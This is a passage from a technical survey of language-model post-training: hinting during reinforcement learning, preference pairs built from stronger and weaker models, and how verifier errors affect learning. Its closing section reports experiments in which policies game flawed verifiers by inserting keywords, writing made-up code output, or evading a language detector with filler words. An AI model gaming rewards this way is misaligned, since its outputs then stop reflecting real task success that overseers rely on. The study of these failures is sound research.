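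Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, got the opposite result with mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, with and without 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress, but performance then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems where the model already earns rewards, at the expense of those where it doesn't. The two findings are compatible if an easy problem helps only when it exercises the procedure that the hard one needs. A small graph requires the same search as a large one, but two competition problems may have little in common.

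#### Hints

Qu and colleagues instead gave the policy the opening of a solution to complete, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* does. They took the openings from human-written solutions and trained on each problem with and without them. The policy never had to imitate the human text. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems, and its single-attempt accuracy on recent competitions was as high as 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

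*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates when hints are worth using. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$ alone and $s$ with a hint. After $K$ failed attempts, $H$ more attempts are more likely to include a success with hints than without them exactly when $s > p$. At $p = 1\%$, sixteen attempts without hints include at least one success 15% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 10%, eight attempts without it and eight with it include at least one success 60% of the time.

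Success with a hint is useful only if the policy later does better without one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this improvement is not automatic, and *Teach to Learn* (2026) notes that training can favor solving with hints over solving without them. *Learning to Hint* trains a second model to write hints based on the policy's latest wrong attempt. It measures how much each correct solution depended on its hint and favors hints that the solution relied on less. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more simply limits exposure by giving hints only for prompts where every attempt in a group has failed. As the policy improves, fewer groups fail and it sees fewer hints. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer in their own experiments to the policy's backtracking. A policy that goes back over the given opening while it reasons passes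 through some of the same intermediate steps it would have to reach unaided, so what it learns there still applies without the hint.

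## Pairs whose order follows from how they were made

The methods described so far compare finished answers to determine which is better. A developer can also set the order in advance by producing one answer with a better procedure and the other with a worse one.

### Building in the order

The simplest way is to use two models. In 2023, Kim and colleagues gave each prompt to a stronger and a weaker language model and assumed that the stronger model's answer was better. They called this method ALMoST. In the same year, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) used two opposing prompts, such as one asking for a harmless answer and one for a harmful answer. Lambert's example of the poem written with and without its condition works the same way.

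Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, point out that opposing prompts usually concern a single quality, which limits how varied the answers are. In their method, the model first answers the prompt normally. The developer decides in advance whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model rewrites the first answer accordingly, using a list of attributes to change, such as relevance and completeness. In one example, the model makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy, so the original becomes the chosen answer. In question answering, summarization and general chat, reward models trained on these pairs predicted preferences more accurately than those trained on other synthetic data.

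Shen and colleagues describe this as a trade between two kinds of error. A judge compares answers that the model would normally write, but some of its labels are wrong. Rewriting on purpose gives fewer wrong labels but less natural answers. If $y_1$ is the first answer, $y_2$ the second, $l$ the label picked in advance and $I$ the rewriting instruction, then training on such pairs amounts to training on ordinary, correctly labelled pairs with each one weighted by

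$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The weight is close to 1 when the instruction hardly changes what the model would have written. It is very large for a planted mistake that the model would almost never make by itself, so much of the training goes into avoiding mistakes that rarely occur.

On hard tasks, making an answer worse is much more reliable than making it better. Any model can flip a sign in a derivation, but a model that cannot finish a proof probably cannot improve one on request. Corruption also works when the original answer is already wrong, since a second error usually makes it worse. This produces a wrong-over-wrong pair, in which both answers are wrong but the original is preferred.

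### Learning from two weak answers

Most of the evidence concerns pairs made by models of different sizes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the quality gap between two answers even if it could already write something as good as the chosen one. In that case, SFT on the chosen answers would not improve the policy and could make it worse, but training on the pairs could teach it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

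They started with UltraFeedback, a set of answers from many models, and removed every answer from a model that was about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

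| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings moved it towards three. Training it to prefer three headings over two taught it to favour more headings, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. The reversed pairs had the opposite effect and the equal pairs almost none, so the direction of the difference caused the increase. The size of the increase is less informative, because even SFT on nine headings overshot to 24.6, which suggests that this count easily climbs too far once it starts to rise.

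The third experiment used ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and each of its answers was preferred over one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the 8B model already wrote, though some of the rejected answers may have been better. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it harder to attribute to preference training in general.

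### Matching data from a much stronger judge

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace a full set of preference data. The Tülu 3 team had collected answers to about 270,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For every prompt, they took the chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the labels cost nothing.

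| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Policy before | After Qwen pairs | After GPT-4o-judged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a judge) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
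| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code, more tests) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs did as well as the expensive ones. They are a less convincing case of learning from weak answers, though, because Qwen 2.5 3B matches the policy only on average, and on MATH it scores twice as high as the policy. On the seven benchmarks where it beats the policy, training added 8.1 points on average, compared with 2.6 on the other four.

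A policy can learn from answers worse than its own, and results from a weaker pair of models show this more clearly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on GSM8K, compared with 76.0 for the policy, yet training the policy to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers over Qwen 0.5B's raised its score to 79.8. On the nine benchmarks where Qwen 1.5B scored below the policy, the average gain was 1.7 points. Still, the policy seems to learn more when the chosen answers come from a model that is better at the task.

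The size-based labels were far from perfect, with GPT-4o agreeing on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so changing about a fifth of the labels changed the average by only half a point. This fits the weak link between label accuracy and results that Yao and colleagues found.

To study the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, Geng and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference in average grade rose to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answer mattered less, and made little difference once the model that wrote it was about as good as the policy. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers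 from the 72B model, but the policy had already been fine-tuned on answers from strong models and may have had little to gain from more.

Training on two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. The probability of both answers fell during this training. The researchers suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then discourages good behavior.

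### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that the idea works in a much simpler setting. The task is to sort points into two classes, and a model is a direction $\theta$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. It puts a point $x$ in the first class if $\langle\theta,x\rangle \ge 0$ and in the second otherwise. The points follow a standard normal distribution, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, which measures the model's alignment, then

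$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha.$$

Two teachers label every point. The better one has direction $\theta_c$ and alignment $\alpha_c$, the worse one $\theta_r$ and $\alpha_r$. For each point, training makes the better teacher's label more likely for the student and the worse teacher's label less likely. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel exactly. When they disagree, the student's direction moves by $x$ or $-x$, whichever brings it closer to the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all points, and with both teachers' vectors scaled to length 1, the student moves along

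$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r.$$

The component of $v$ in the correct direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are poor. Errors the teachers share cancel in the subtraction.

The rest of $v$ consists of the errors in which the teachers differ, and these can do harm if the student already makes them. Let $\alpha_0$ be the student's alignment and let $\omega$ be the overlap between the student's errors and those in $v$, which is the inner product of their components perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first steps of training improve the student exactly when

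$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\omega.$$

For example, a student with alignment 0.8 is about 80% accurate, and teachers with alignments 0.5 and 0.3 are about 67% and 60% accurate. The left side is then $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves only if $\omega$ is below $0.072/0.8 = 0.09$. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, $\omega$ could be as high as 0.77, far above this limit. With randomly drawn teachers, however, the overlap is usually small, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The condition then holds about 88% of the time in 100 dimensions and more than 99.9% of the time in 1,000. The full theorem also covers the noise from training on a limited number of points.

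The improvement can be small, however. As training continues, the student moves along $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\theta_0$ is its starting direction and $\lambda$ grows with each step. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student's accuracy peaks at 79.6%, up from 79.5%. Training for about twice as long as it takes to reach that peak cancels the gain. If training continues indefinitely, the student's direction approaches that of $v$, which is about 55% accurate.

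The student can do much better if the teachers' errors point in the same direction, because most of them cancel. With the same three alignments, it can reach about 88%. This may be why two models from one family make a good pair, since they probably share many mistakes.

Real language models differ from this setting in two ways. The gradient of the proof's loss stays at full strength, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. More seriously, the errors of real models are not random directions. Models learn from much of the same text, and a larger model may repeat a popular misconception more fluently than a smaller one. If the policy shares the misconception, training it to prefer the larger model's response would strengthen the misconception.

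### The policy learns everything that separates the pair

The pairs in the headings experiment were meant to differ in their number of headings. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, and DPO has no means of separating the differences the developer cares about from the rest.

For example, Qwen 2.5 3B did worse than the smaller 1.5B model on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The 3B model averaged 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1, but the 3B model's answers were still the chosen ones. After training on this pair, the Tülu policy's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The GPT-4o-judged data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the training prompts may account for part of the drop.

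In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar side effects in models that answer questions by searching for documents. Qwen3-8B initially checked the information it found in 57% of cases and adapted its searches in 24%. Training it to prefer answers from the 7B version of Search-R1, a search model, over those from the 3B version raised adaptive searching to 89% but cut checking to 5%. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen3 4B over those from Qwen3 1.7B did roughly the reverse, raising checking to 76% and cutting adaptive searching to 15%. Both pairs improved the average score, so someone looking only at scores would have missed these changes.

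Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily a policy can pick up such differences. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it does not separate the two answers, picks the chosen one with accuracy

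$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone can predict the label 75% of the time. More prompts do not help, because the same two models write every pair. The overall average can also hide the problem if one model uses more bullet points in mathematics and the other uses more in chat. The feature may then look harmless over the whole dataset while still predicting the label within each subject.

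Length is the most obvious feature of this kind. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B on 82% of prompts, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer one than Gemma 2 9B on 87%. In two pairings of OLMo 2 models, however, the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time. Formatting is another clue. For arithmetic problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text, numbered lists and the markers around the final answer. It separated chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly for one pair of models, and fairly well for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length.

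Length bias probably does not explain the Tülu result, because the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777). The rejected answers may have been longer because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

### Adoption and later tests

The best-known adopter is *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, where some of Geng's co-authors also work. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used Qwen3 32B for the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. They did this because a judge needs a varied pool of answers to choose from, and few openly available models showed their reasoning at the time. The report names SmolLM3 as another reasoning model whose developers used preference training, which most similar projects skipped.

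In a test with a 7B reasoning model, more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's answers, raised it to 72.9. With DPO, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 58.8% to 66.3%, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. DPO also helped when used before reinforcement learning. In single runs, the average was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when DPO was added between the two.

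For the version without long reasoning, the developers compared several sources of preferences. The starting model averaged 51.9, and the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2, raised this to 55.5. Using a newer judge and newer models to write the answers gave no further gain (55.4), probably because all the answers were good and the pairs had little contrast. Adding weaker models to the pool and always rejecting the lowest-scored answer raised the average to 57.4. Pairs ordered by model size did about as well (57.6), and combining the two kinds of pairs raised it to 60.4. The size of the quality gap between the two answers therefore matters for judged pairs too, and a judge adds information that model size does not capture.

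In a fifth of the size-based pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so for chat prompts the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This shortened the model's answers and at first lowered its mathematics scores, but after reinforcement learning the model with shorter answers did better.

Curci and colleagues got much worse results from size-based pairs. They took prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. They then trained six policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data improved all six, by 2.2 points on average. The new pairs improved three and made three worse, with an average change of −0.4 points. Four other pairings, tested on four of the policies, also did much worse than the original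 data in most cases.

The researchers think the policies learned style instead of quality. During training, policies became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers when only two models had written them, yet their benchmark scores improved less. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because pairs with a large and consistent quality gap are also easier to tell apart. To test the idea, the researchers used nine models in three tiers of ability and always chose the answer from the higher tier. For three of four policies, this closed 16% to 39% of the distance between the average single pair and the judged data. The fourth did not improve. A mix of styles seems to help somewhat, but most of the judged data's advantage must have come from something else, perhaps the judge.

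It is not clear why size-based pairs matched judged data for Geng and colleagues but not for Curci and colleagues. The two groups used different models to write the answers, and most of the policies Curci and colleagues tested were smaller or older. Curci and colleagues also found that learning rates suitable for the judged data often did serious damage with size-based pairs. At the least, the method is less dependable than the Tülu result suggests.

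A developer can also combine pairs from several families after training. Sun and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of three families and merged them. On four reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-8B rose from 72.5 to 77.2 with the best single pair and to 79.3 with the merged adapters. Training once on the pairs from all three families gave 74.9. In the search experiments, merging the Search-R1 and Qwen3 adapters produced a model that checked information in 61% of cases and adapted its searches in 57%, without the sharp drop that each pair had caused alone.

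Another pair from the same study shows that choosing a larger and a smaller model from the same family is not enough to make a useful pair. ZeroSearch trains search models against a simulated search engine. Training the policy to prefer responses from the 7B ZeroSearch model over those from the 3B model lowered its score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two models had practised in simulations of different difficulty and learned different habits, so the larger was not just a better version of the smaller.

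### How much benchmarks can tell about tasks without answers

Almost all of these results come from tasks with an answer key, because researchers used the key to measure success. It is unclear whether the results carry over to tasks without one.

Model size orders pairs less accurately on reasoning tasks than the overall results might suggest. Sun and colleagues checked their pairs against gold answers, but only about a fifth of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong. In those pairs, the larger model had the right answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search questions, but only about 66% of the time on arithmetic. The check can't show whether the larger model's answer was closer when both were wrong, and those pairs matter most on very hard tasks.

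Correctness may also be only part of what a policy learns. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of mathematics solutions written by the smaller Nemotron-4B. They tried every combination of right and wrong answers. The policy scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones worked best, but its score rose even when the preference was reversed.

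This could help with tasks that lack answers, since it suggests that pairs can be useful without differing in correctness. Lee and colleagues think the policy learns from the quality of the reasoning. In another experiment, they had a judge rate how well each step followed from the last, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500. But a gain from pairs in the wrong order might also mean that the policy learned something unrelated to mathematical ability, such as a way of laying out solutions. The results differ by only a point or two, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

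Some of the gains on Tülu probably have a similar source. Geng and colleagues read through the pairs and found some in which the 3B model wrote out its reasoning and the 1.5B model gave only an answer. A policy that learns to write out its reasoning will solve more competition problems even if it learns no new mathematics. This is a real improvement, but it would help little with problems that the policy cannot solve with any amount of reasoning.

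The *Olmo 3* results are more encouraging on this point. After DPO, the reasoning model solved more AIME problems even when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so training did more than raise its success rate on problems it could already solve. However, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scored 71.0% on AIME 2025, against 58.8% for the policy. No stronger model exists for a task at the limit of what any model can do. The wrong-over-wrong experiments of Yao and colleagues are closer to that situation, and their gains varied widely from task to task.

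Without an answer key, a developer also cannot tell when to stop training. *Olmo 3* found that adding more pairs eventually made the model worse, and that the best amount differed by task. Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while accuracy on AIME 2024 was still rising. The developers chose the amount by checking benchmark scores. On a task without gold labels, a developer would have to use the stopping point from a similar task that has them, and hope that the larger model is better at both tasks.

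## How errors in the reward change what a model learns

Judges, heuristics and majority votes all make mistakes. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the number of mistakes poorly predicted how well DPO would work. Mistakes can do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new answers during training and can shift towards those its verifier wrongly accepts.

### Two error rates and the index J

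A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, and a false negative is a right answer that does not. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn the reward. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that miss out on it. Subtracting both from one gives a single measure of how informative the verifier is:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

Youden's index, $J$, is the probability that a right answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that decides by coin toss has $J = 0$. If wrong answers earn the reward more often than right ones, $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right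 answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50.

Suppose the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right and not on anything else about it. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + J\,c,$$

which gives FPR for a wrong answer and $1 - \text{FNR}$ for a right one. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the mean reward of a large group is $\text{FPR} + Jp$. GRPO subtracts this mean, which leaves $J(c - p)$ on average. A perfect verifier would leave $c - p$. The false positive rate has dropped out as a separate term, and the errors have multiplied the learning signal by $J$. When both error rates equal $1-q$, $J$ is $2q - 1$, the same factor by which random label mistakes shrink DPO's average update.

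GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, took this into account and found that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = \text{FPR} + Jp.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the direction of training depends only on the sign of $J$. In their theory, accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative.

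### Learning when most rewarded answers are wrong

Suppose the policy succeeds on a hard task 5% of the time, and the verifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right, and the verifier rewards 45 of them. It also rewards 190 of the 950 wrong answers. Only 45 of the 235 rewarded answers, or 19%, are right. A developer who used the rewarded answers for SFT would train the policy mostly on mistakes.

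Yet reinforcement learning can still make progress, because $J$ is 0.7. The mean reward is 0.235, so on average a right answer scores 0.665 above the mean and a wrong one 0.035 below it. These gaps are exactly 70% of the 0.95 and 0.05 that a perfect verifier would give. Most rewarded answers are wrong, but four out of five wrong answers earn nothing, and their combined effect on the policy slightly outweighs that of the false positives, so training still moves the policy away from wrong answers.

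Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss of signal larger than 30%. On a hard prompt, a perfect verifier rarely gives a reward, so the standard deviation is small (0.22) and dividing by it amplifies each success. False positives raise the standard deviation to 0.42, which weakens this amplification. In a very large group, the advantage gap between right and wrong answers falls to about 36% of its value with a perfect verifier. In a group of eight, the gap falls only to about 58%, because small groups limit it even when the verifier is perfect.

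Rad and colleagues tested these error rates, among others, by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems, so if the training problems were similar, only about 40% of the programs that earned a reward at the start were correct. The table shows averages over five runs.

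| FPR | FNR | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results followed $J$ closely, and a slightly negative $J$ wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. In the two runs with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation in the formula for the advantages may explain part of the difference. At a success rate of 13% and with the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the formula gives a signal about a quarter stronger when all the errors are false negatives.

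### How much random error training can absorb

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not its final accuracy. By their estimate, training with a verifier with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Their runs do not show whether the noisy policies would catch up, because the runs ended after 1,410 steps with those policies still behind. The conclusion also assumes training without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Rad and colleagues add the penalty to their equations, accuracy levels off where the penalty balances the effect of the reward. Errors weaken that effect, so accuracy levels off at a lower value, and longer training cannot close the gap.

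Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked for the error rate at which random errors start to hurt training. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. For each prompt, with probability $p$, they inverted every test result for all 16 programs. Inverting the results reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times its value without errors, which matches $J$.

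Late in training, the policy scored 0.890 with clean rewards, between 0.882 and 0.885 with error rates from 5% to 20%, 0.870 at 30%, and 0.806 at 40%. Error rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it includes only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from using just 90 validation problems. The task was fairly easy for this model, which scored 0.487 before training, so the result may not carry over to tasks it rarely solves.

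Inverting a whole group is also a mild form of error. At a 10% inversion rate, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted the results of individual programs, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. The average reward for any one program is the same in all three cases, but inverting whole groups leaves the ranking within each group either intact or fully reversed. Individual errors scramble the ranking, and GRPO then rescales those rewards. These comparisons rest on two runs for each kind of individual error.

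At an error rate of 50%, $J$ is zero, yet the best score rose to 0.599. Plesner and colleagues had left intact a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a properly marked block of code. The policy could therefore learn to mark its code properly even when the rewards carried no information about whether the code worked. The improvement did not last in every run, and the late average was 0.355, with very large differences between runs.

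Other studies found both more and less tolerance of reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also summarize a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in that study. The sign of $J$ is a useful first check, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the training setup.

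### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Plesner and colleagues redrew the reward errors each time a problem came up, so no particular mistake earned the reward consistently. A wrong entry in an answer key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up and never rewards the right one.

The harm from a wrong answer in the key depends on how often the policy gives that answer. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 40% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the key contains the common wrong answer, the FNR on this question is 100% and the FPR is 40 out of 70, or 57%, so $J$ is −0.57. If the key contains a wrong answer that the policy never gives, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing from the question under GRPO. The most damaging wrong labels are therefore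 those that match answers the model already tends to give, and a model that writes its own answer key will produce many of them.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied labels of this kind. Shao and colleagues had earlier collected wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used them as the answer key and reported results within 5% of training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels by hand and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had missed an equivalent expression. To remove the correct labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, compared the labels with the lists and used another model to catch differences in notation. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions.

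Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining labels, all of them wrong, gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems, and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that any improvement over the starting model came from learning the format. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

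The training reward was on average 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, so it did not reveal the errors. It was higher because the model already gave many of the wrong answers and soon gave more. The model's solutions also became shorter. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

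Human errors in a real dataset had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 database queries from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with such queries, were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. This experiment is closer to practice than the first, although few developers would knowingly train on data in which 62% of the labels are wrong.

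### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong label affects only the question it belongs to, but if a verifier accepts any answer with a certain feature, the policy can use that feature on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The task is simple enough for a program to track true accuracy throughout training. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, which before training was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

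| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

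Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered Qwen's accuracy by a few points at most, while rewarding the word "python" lowered it to nearly zero. Rewarding "Certainly" did much less harm because the policy learned to put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum properly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code instead and, since it couldn't run it, made up the output.

Once nearly every answer contains the keyword, every answer in a group earns the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. With "Certainly", this happened before the policy had finished learning arithmetic, so its accuracy stopped rising. With "python", wrong answers that contained code had been earning higher rewards than right answers without it, and the policy had unlearned the arithmetic by the time the rewards became equal.

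Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. For a feature $t$, it is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers with the feature and $A^*$ the advantage under correct rewards. A positive value means that answers with the feature are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

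| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | $C(t)$ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rarer at the start. Correct answers without the phrase became common first, and the phrase disappeared. A harmful feature therefore has to be common enough for training to reinforce it before the policy learns to earn the reward by answering correctly. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python", and the verifier's error did not harm it.

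A feature also has to earn the reward reliably for a policy to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, neither policy exploited it, because a correct answer was a surer way to earn the reward. Training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer fell to zero.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost no answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to write its calculations in Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

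These experiments use one simple task and errors that the researchers planted, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Policies have also exploited real judges during training.

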